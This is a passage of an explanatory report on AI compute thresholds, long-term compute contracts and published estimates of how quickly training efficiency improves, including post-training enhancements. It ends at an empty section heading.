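# Compute thresholds and existing contracts as AI training becomes more efficient

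## How can a compute contract change legal status when nobody alters it?

Many rules for artificial intelligence apply once a developer has used more than a fixed amount of computation, called a compute threshold, to train a model. A developer that exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, for example, or test the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order that President Trump later revoked had one of 10^26.

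Developers often get computing power through compute contracts, which are agreements to sell, lease or host AI chips or to provide cloud computing. These contracts can last for years, during which researchers find ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. A contract that looked harmless when signed can therefore end up supplying the computing power for the kind of model lawmakers had in mind when they set a compute threshold, even if neither party changes its terms. Whether anyone's legal duties change as a result depends on what the lawmakers chose to count.

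### Operations as a stand-in for danger

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, typically adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second, but training thresholds use the total number of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens that total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week of continuous work. At that rate, 3,000 of these chips would perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. In a real training run they would perform somewhat fewer, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

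Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. There is no settled standard for what belongs in the total. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage of training on a very large body of data. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts work done to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out, partly because it usually adds only about one per cent to the total. For a run close to a threshold, though, the choice of definition could determine whether the total exceeds it.

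Lawmakers care about operations because more compute has generally meant a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands. As developers add compute, along with data and model size, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

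Training compute also has practical advantages that better measures of risk lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an outsider can check the figure. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

Training compute remains a crude proxy for risk. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, yet they think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, and later tests to determine the safeguards.

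### What the parties sign, and what the supplier can see

In a chip sale, the buyer takes the hardware and the seller's role ends at delivery, apart from warranty and support. Under a reserved cloud capacity contract, the supplier keeps the chips in its own data centre and the customer pays to use a set quantity of them for a set term. Under a hosting contract, the customer brings chips it owns or leases and rents the building, power and cooling.

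Compute contracts have long terms, and those terms have been growing. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that its average contract length rose from four years to five during 2025. The term starts on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity, so it may begin well after the contract is signed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a wider range of contract lengths when it filed to go public in October 2026. The filing listed purchase commitments of one to 20 years, five-year equipment leases from Broadcom, and 20-year terms for some power and data-centre arrangements, according to the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). An amended filing in November put the company's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for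 computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Hundreds of billions of dollars of that total fall due after 2030.

Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customer often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It would therefore still owe the money if a rule made the capacity less useful. Some contracts, however, can be cancelled early. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement for SpaceX to supply Anthropic with cloud capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A lawmaker worried about old contracts may need to look at the notice clause more than the end date.

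*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies and conversations with large and small cloud suppliers to establish what they record about their customers. Suppliers know who pays, which hardware the customer has booked and for how many hours, how much power the machines draw and how heavily they exchange data. Heim and colleagues judge this enough to recognise a large training run and estimate how many operations it uses. Cloud services are normally designed so that the supplier can't see the customer's code, training data or settings.

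These findings concern firms that operate data centres. A chip seller cannot measure how much its hardware is used after delivery, and a landlord who only hosts a customer's machines may see little beyond their electricity use.

Efficiency gains come from the customer's code, data and settings, which the supplier can't see. So a supplier that can count its customer's operations reasonably well may still not know how much the customer gets out of each one.

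### Effective compute

Effective compute is a way of putting both things into one number:

E = C × g^t

Here C is the physical compute of a training run in FLOP, g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since a chosen base date. Take the 3,000 chips above, good for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and suppose that efficiency triples every year, so that g = 3. A run of the same size one year after the base date is worth 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the base date's efficiency. After two years it is worth 2.7 × 10^26. (The 3 is an illustration. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which efficiency doubles every nine months, which makes g about 2.5.)

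Solved for time, the formula gives how long a run of fixed size takes to reach a threshold T expressed in effective compute: t = log(T/C) / log g. With T at 10^26 and the other figures as before, t is about 1.1 years, even though the run starts at less than a third of the threshold. To stay below the threshold for a full five-year term, the contract's first run would have to be 243 times smaller than the threshold, since 3^5 = 243. If g is 2.5, the required factor is still about 98.

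The formula treats C as fixed, but a contract may not fix it. A customer who has reserved 3,000 chips for five years can double a run's physical compute, with no gain in efficiency, by letting it go on for two years instead of one. A customer who has leased a building and a power supply can fill the building with better chips, in which case C grows along with g^t. Anthropic's strategy is similar. Global Data Center Hub quotes it as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips).

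Another problem with g is that efficiency can only be measured against a performance test, and different tests can give different figures. Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which test to use or at what stage of a model's life to apply it. They add that outsiders would need access to a company's private methods to check the result, and in 2024 they advised regulators against using effective compute for the time being. Effective compute works well for thinking about old contracts, but as a legal test it would give the supplier a duty that depends on facts the supplier cannot see.

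### Four meanings of "becomes dangerous"

Suppose the 3,000-chip contract is two years old, its customer trains one model a year at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law sets a threshold of 10^26 physical FLOP. If someone now says the contract has become dangerous, they could be referring to any of four events.

Lawmakers may have changed the threshold. If they lower it to 10^25, the law covers the customer's next run, even though the chips, the methods and the contract haven't changed. This is a change of legal status in the ordinary sense, because it has a date and both parties can read about it.

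A threshold can also stay the same while the model capability it corresponds to changes. Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as the first model whose training passed 10^25 FLOP. At the time, that figure marked the most advanced model in the world. As training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and matching GPT-4 takes less compute. This doesn't change anyone's duties, but it does change how well the threshold fits the risk that led lawmakers to adopt it.

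A third possibility is that the customer has used the new methods to train a more capable model on the same chips. Progress in the field affects this contract only when the customer starts a new run. The physical count is still 3 × 10^25, so no duty arises under this law. If lawmakers had written the threshold in effective compute, the run would have crossed it and the contract would now be serving a regulated model, even though the supplier's records of hours and power would look the same as the year before.

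Finally, the developer may have improved a model that it trained earlier, by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such post-training enhancements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. This work may happen on other hardware and after the original contract has ended. If the developer has published the model, other people can do it too. A duty on the original compute supplier would then fall on a party with no control over the improvements.

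Under a fixed threshold in physical FLOP, if the customer keeps training at the same scale, only the lawmakers' decision changes the contract's legal status. The other three events change the risk, or how well the rule fits the risk, but leave the legal position mostly unchanged. The complaint that old contracts escape the law and the complaint that the law disturbs old contracts are therefore about different events, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

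### Finished contracts and running ones

The effect of a new rule also depends on how much of the contract the parties have already carried out. Once a seller has delivered its chips and been paid, a regulator can no longer stop the sale. A new rule can still regulate what the owner does with the chips afterward.

A cloud contract is different because the supplier performs it anew each day. Heim and colleagues rate withdrawing a customer's access as highly feasible, and suppliers already do it. But to shut down one particular model, a supplier would need to see the customer's code or data, so in practice it may have to cut off either everything the customer runs or nothing.

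Many large agreements fall between these cases because the parties have signed them but performance has not begun. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, with start dates from 2026 to 2028. The lessor may already have borrowed money and built on the strength of such a lease, according to Global Data Center Hub's explanation of how these sites are financed. The same chips can also be covered by two contracts at different stages. If a company buys chips outright and places them in someone else's building, the sale is complete but the hosting continues, and the host can still switch off the power.

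### More developers reach a given capability, and the leaders move ahead

Even lawmakers who are free to change the threshold have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Pilz and colleagues explain why the choice isn't obvious. They study how much performance a developer gets for its money and split this into two steps. An investment i buys f_h(i) operations, depending on hardware prices. Those operations then yield performance according to the state of the algorithms, f_a. Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions improve over time. This makes their "compute efficiency" broader than g, which leaves out chip prices.

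More efficient training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a given budget, including the largest, can train a better model each year. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with an imaginary "Capability X". The biggest spenders reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By then the biggest spenders have developed stronger capabilities. If Capability X is dangerous, the biggest spenders will therefore encounter the danger before anyone else does.

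The access effect is a reason to lower a threshold. If the compute needed for Capability X falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep covering every model with that capability. Heim and Koessler regard that pace as an upper limit, because society may get better at coping with models of a given strength. A falling threshold also covers smaller and smaller developers, for whom the paperwork is a greater burden.

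A rule meant to cover only the leading developers may need a higher threshold over time. The compute used to train the largest models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and cheaper chips let other firms follow. Unless it is raised, a threshold that once covered only the most advanced developer comes to cover companies well behind it. Better algorithms do not by themselves push anyone over a threshold set in physical FLOP, since they leave the count unchanged. The pressure to raise the threshold comes mainly from cheaper hardware and larger budgets, while the pressure to lower it comes from better algorithms, and both can be strong at once.

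Researchers disagree about how long a rule for leaders would remain worth having. MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, argues in a policy brief that each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement, and that "meek" models with modest budgets will in time approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues accept that diminishing returns would shrink the leaders' advantage, and claim only that oversight of the largest spenders addresses the worst risks "at least for a time". If the gap closes, a threshold that rises with the leaders' compute will leave out more and more models that are nearly as capable as theirs.

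Whether the law comes to cover the 3,000-chip contract depends on how the threshold changes. If the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year, the contract's annual run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes covered during the second year. If the threshold rises with the largest models, the same run falls further below it every year, even though the model it produces gets better.

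## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Whether a falling threshold would reach the 3,000-chip contract in its second year depends on g, the factor by which training efficiency grows each year. The best-known estimate of g is a little under 3, and other published figures range from about 1.3 to 60. Estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure how little compute it now takes to match an older model, and others measure how much more the same amount of compute can do. A customer with a fixed number of chips mostly needs the second measure, for which there is less evidence.

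### Halving every eight months

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result shows how well a model predicts the next word in a standard collection of text, and the size of its prediction error is called the loss. They then fitted an equation in which models get more out of their size and their training text every year:

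L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), D is the amount of training text and t is time in years. A, B, α and β are constants, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two rates add, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g = e^(a+b) each year. The researchers tried around 90 variants of the equation and compared how well each predicted results they had held back. In the variant they chose, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months. A halving time of H months gives g = 2^(12/H), or about 2.8 here.

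That figure is very uncertain. The preprint gives a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, which puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. The conference version keeps the eight-month estimate but gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, which puts g between 1.5 and 64. The later interval is wider, despite its lower confidence level, because the team calculated it from updated data. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, explains this in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Over a five-year contract, efficiency would rise roughly sevenfold if the compute needed halved every 22 months, and about 180-fold if it halved every eight months.

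Ho also accepts a criticism from researcher Parker Whitfill that the equation wrongly assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, or the worst, the estimate would mix the effect of compute with the effect of methods. Ho writes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The eight-month figure is still widely used, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study, close to the preprint's interval.

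### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had found for 2012 to 2023. They first ran ablations, removing one component of a model at a time to measure how much more compute it then needed. In small models, most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Switching from an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would predict a 21.7-fold total. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested raised the total to only about 76-fold.

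They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at a loose error target to 29-fold at a stricter one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage. Methods like this, whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, are called scale-dependent innovations.

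The only other large scale-dependent gain they identified was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. The older rule gave too little weight to text. The correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and everything they counted besides the two scale-dependent changes was worth 2.6. All the gains multiplied together come to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, progress over the whole period might have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips.

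If this is right, the formula E = C × g^t is too simple, because the multiplier depends on the size of the run as well as the date. A developer that trains larger models every year gets a larger efficiency gain from the Transformer each year, even without inventing anything. An estimate based only on dates will count this gain as new progress in algorithms.

Whether efficiency appears to grow can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Nobody signing a compute contract today plans to train an LSTM, so growth against that baseline is a poor guide to what the contract will produce.

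The study's weak point is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Ho objects that the first version extended the results to 10^23. The study may also err in the other direction. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10^20 in the other, so the constant factor of two is probably too low.

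Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured efficiency gains directly with small training runs. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which a single A100 could perform in about nine hours at its rated speed. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year (1.49 to 1.65 within one standard deviation). Over six years, better text alone gave a 12-fold gain, and better model designs alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

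*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives a similar figure for model design. It estimates that all such improvements since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, together amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year. The essay relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it adds little independent support, and its author admits having no experience training language models.

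### Newer models, faster estimates

Studies of models released since 2023 tend to give higher numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

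To find k, the researchers needed models that shared a training recipe but differed in size, and they had enough data for only three families of Llama, Meta's openly published models. The average k was 0.168 and the yearly rise in b was 0.297, which makes g about 6. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change g a lot. The estimate of g is 4 using only Llama 2 and 20 using only Llama 3.1. Across all three families and their margins of error, it ranges from 1 to 50. When the researchers followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, they estimated g at 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They assumed throughout that gains don't depend on scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

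The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly developers can match a capability that others have already reached. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that score with the least training compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

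The individual lines range from about 2 at one score to 30,000 at another. One critic objected that two very large models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people think their developers used compute inefficiently, which would make the models easier to match with less compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the average had moved a lot for the loss of two data points.

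The method is also open to doubt because newer developers may train specifically for the tests, and newer models often use far more compute to answer each question, which doesn't count as training compute. Even so, Scher and the critic ended up with similar predictions. Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach a score that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had achieved in September 2025 would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

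*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses much more data, covering 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separates the effect of compute from progress shared by the whole field and from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year. But the least compute any major developer had needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold, and with small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. If those falls took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, the yearly factors are about 6 and 60. The same dataset can therefore support a g of 3.4 or 60, depending on whether one follows the whole field or the most efficient developer.

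The prices that companies charge for using their models also provide evidence. *Price of Progress*, a separate study by Gundlach and other researchers quoted in the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware and found an efficiency gain of around 3× a year. This gain concerns the cost of running a model after training. The essay attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, so the figure may be a poor guide to how much compute a new leading model needs.

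Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability, counting all stages of training, was falling by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

### The estimates in one unit

The last column of the table shows how long it would be before the 3,000-chip contract's annual run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP was equivalent to 10^26 FLOP at the start date's efficiency, if each row's g applied to that run. Several of these values of g wouldn't apply, because the researchers studied much smaller runs or a different kind of progress.

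| Source | What the researchers measured | g per year | Range | Months to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Model design since 2018, without the Transformer | under 1.3 | none given | over 55 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | All progress 2012–2023, at 10^16 FLOP | about 1.3 | none given | 55 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data 2019–2025, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 32 |
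| Gundlach and colleagues | All progress 2012–2023, with runs growing as they did | 2.1 | none given | 19 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, preprint | Compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 | 14 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, conference version | The same | 2.8 | 1.5–64 | 14 |
| *Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | about 3 | none given | 13 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.4 | none given | 12 |
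| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models at each date | 6 | 1–50 | 8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute for a fixed score, major developers | about 6 | none given | 8 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best methods at each date | 9 | 3–40 | 7 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All stages of training | 10 | 2–50 | 6 |
| MIRI, median | Least compute for a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–200, around a best guess of 20 | 5 |
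| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 | as above | 4 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute for a fixed score, all developers | about 60 | none given | 4 |

Some of the spread in estimates reflects uncertainty, but much of it comes from measuring different things. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates one such difference with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of just over 3-fold. If it also trained a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods might take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the reported gain came from using the new methods at a larger scale.

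Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies are based on the comparison with the larger model. The 2.5 figure is the relevant one for a contract of fixed size, and Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

Distillation makes catch-up estimates differ from the others. When a small model is distilled from a large one, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, even though someone had to train the large one first. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. MIRI's estimate includes distilled models, reasonably, because followers do learn from leaders' models. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, to isolate what better methods achieve in the final training run.

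The estimate also depends on the test. When Mertens and colleagues switched from a broad benchmark to one of hard mathematics problems, their estimate of shared progress over the same period rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. A regulator worried about biological weapons or hacking would need an estimate based on those abilities, and the table doesn't include one.

### What the same chips can do a year later

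Some measured progress comes from techniques, such as Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, that yield further gains only as training runs get larger. A customer that already uses these techniques gets no further gains from them under a contract that fixes the amount of compute. It benefits only from discoveries made after the contract begins, and only by as much as each one helps at the contract's scale.

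Forethought illustrates the difference with figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. With training runs growing as they actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold. As yearly factors, these are about 3.5 and 1.9. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which a developer can make only once. (Even the starting date is debatable. Ho takes nearly the same total gain and gets 2.2 a year, which implies a period of about twelve years.)

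One comparison is at a more useful scale. Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released about five years earlier, but does substantially better on a test of general knowledge. From this and similar models, Ho derives an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

The evidence on fixed compute suggests a g between 1.5 and 5. At 1.5, the 3,000-chip contract's annual run would be worth 10^26 FLOP after about three years, and at 5 after nine months. Both fall within a five-year term, so for a contract that starts this close to the threshold, the exact rate affects when it crosses but not whether it does. A contract that starts a hundred times below the threshold would take more than eleven years to cross at 1.5 and less than three at 5, so whether it crosses within the term would depend on g.

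The low end of this range comes from runs about three million times smaller than the contract's. Scale-dependence suggests that better model designs would help the larger run more, but Patel and Han expect better data to help it less, because a large model can also learn from mediocre text. Most of the gain they measured came from data, so it's hard to say whether the low end should be raised or lowered for a run of the contract's size.

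Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from new algorithms than developers with small ones. If this were the only factor, a contract as small as 100 chips should become dangerous more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the most advanced models to compute, but their data show large efficiency gains among small models catching up to what only big ones could do before. MIRI's analysis includes a similar case from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute.

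A reader might not take this as proof that new algorithms work better on small runs. The two findings can both be true.

 

Small developers can train on the output of large developers' stronger models, as in distillation, which doesn't require a method that favours small runs. Careful selection of training text also seems to help small models most. The model that reaches a given score with the least compute is by definition unusually efficient, so an ordinary customer with 100 chips is unlikely to match it. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single company, a model near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom.

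So efficiency gains help a small contract's customer slowly if it has to find new methods alone, and quickly if it is following another developer. Suppose a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another firm has 100 A100s, which can supply about 10^24 FLOP a year. Efficiency gains would close the thirtyfold gap in seven and a half years at Patel and Han's rate of 1.57, about three years at a g of 3, and about fifteen months at MIRI's 16. Since the biggest spenders usually reach a capability first, the faster rates often apply to small contracts.

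Those rates can't continue for a whole contract term, however, because compounding a factor of 16 or 60 over five years would give absurd results. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't give access to a higher one. Once a customer has caught up with the leaders, it has no better model to distill, and its progress slows to the rate at which the field finds new methods.

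This distinction also bears on a policy disagreement. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for the fall in compute needed. It argues that thresholds will have to fall and that small, unmonitored groups of chips could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than people had assumed. This argument is strongest when the cap applies to everyone, because it then also limits the models that small developers can learn from. If a threshold only requires developers to notify a regulator, the leaders can still train larger models and other developers can still copy them.

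### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Nearly all of these estimates use data from before 2026, when AI systems did much less of the research. Anthropic says Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 as part of a debate about whether to slow the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. None of these measures training efficiency, so they don't provide a new value for g.

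The outside evaluation organisation METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the estimate is hard for others to check.

If training efficiency were also improving twice as fast, two years of progress would fit into one and g would be squared. A g of 3 would become 9, and 1.57 would become about 2.5. But METR assessed the pace of development at a single company, and efficiency there may not have sped up by the same amount. Customers elsewhere also have to wait for the company's methods to spread. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside estimate, put the speed-up in overall AI progress at only 1.15- to 1.2-fold.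 It put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6-fold, but engineering is just one part of research. Applied to efficiency alone, a 1.2-fold speed-up would raise a g of 3 to about 3.7.

Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that METR attributes 80 per cent of it to AI, but argues that the share is below half. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company that gives them AI assistants will also want to give them more chips. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the compute for experiments as well makes it twice as fast.

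If Tadepalli is right, compute contracts and g affect each other. A customer may use its chips for thousands of small experiments without coming near a training threshold, but what it learns can make every other customer's chips more productive, including those under contracts signed years before.

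## How much can a model improve after its main training run?

A customer benefits from better training methods only when it trains a new model. But a developer can also make a finished model more capable, often with a small fraction of the compute it took to train. These post-training enhancements now account for much of the progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, although OpenAI didn't announce the first, o1, until late 2024.

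### What developers do to a finished model

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a chosen dataset, such as a collection of medical images, which changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model learns from its own attempts at a task. For example, a program checks the model's answers to maths problems, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both methods use training compute that is included in a count of all training but not in a count of the original run.

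Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser, or build software around it that lets it plan, keep notes and correct its mistakes. This may take little or no fine-tuning. Users can also improve results by using more computation per answer, known as inference scaling (inference means running a trained model). They let the model reason for longer, or have it make several attempts and pick the best. Counts of training compute don't include this computation, however much is used.

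A distilled model's compute count includes its own training but not the training of the "teacher" model whose answers it learned from. The teacher's training may have used hundreds of times as much compute.

### A common unit for the gains

In 2023 it was hard to say whether a web browser improved a model more than fine-tuning did, because researchers had measured the two on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such results into training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then enhances it. If a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

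CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the model as much as training it with five times the compute would have. The researchers used published results rather than running their own experiments. They often relied on cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, so many of their figures are lower bounds.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of original training | Compute per answer, as a multiple |
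|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| LATS: agent software that explores and revises several solutions | over 10 on a coding test | none | 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
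| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | 10% | 1 |
| Orca: distillation from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues found were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. A few gains were far higher. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 at that skill but none on many other language tests. A gain that large can simply mean that more pre-training does little for the skill in question, and researchers may also choose tests on which their method does well. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so multiplying the gains in the table would probably give a total that is far too high.

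### Reasoning training

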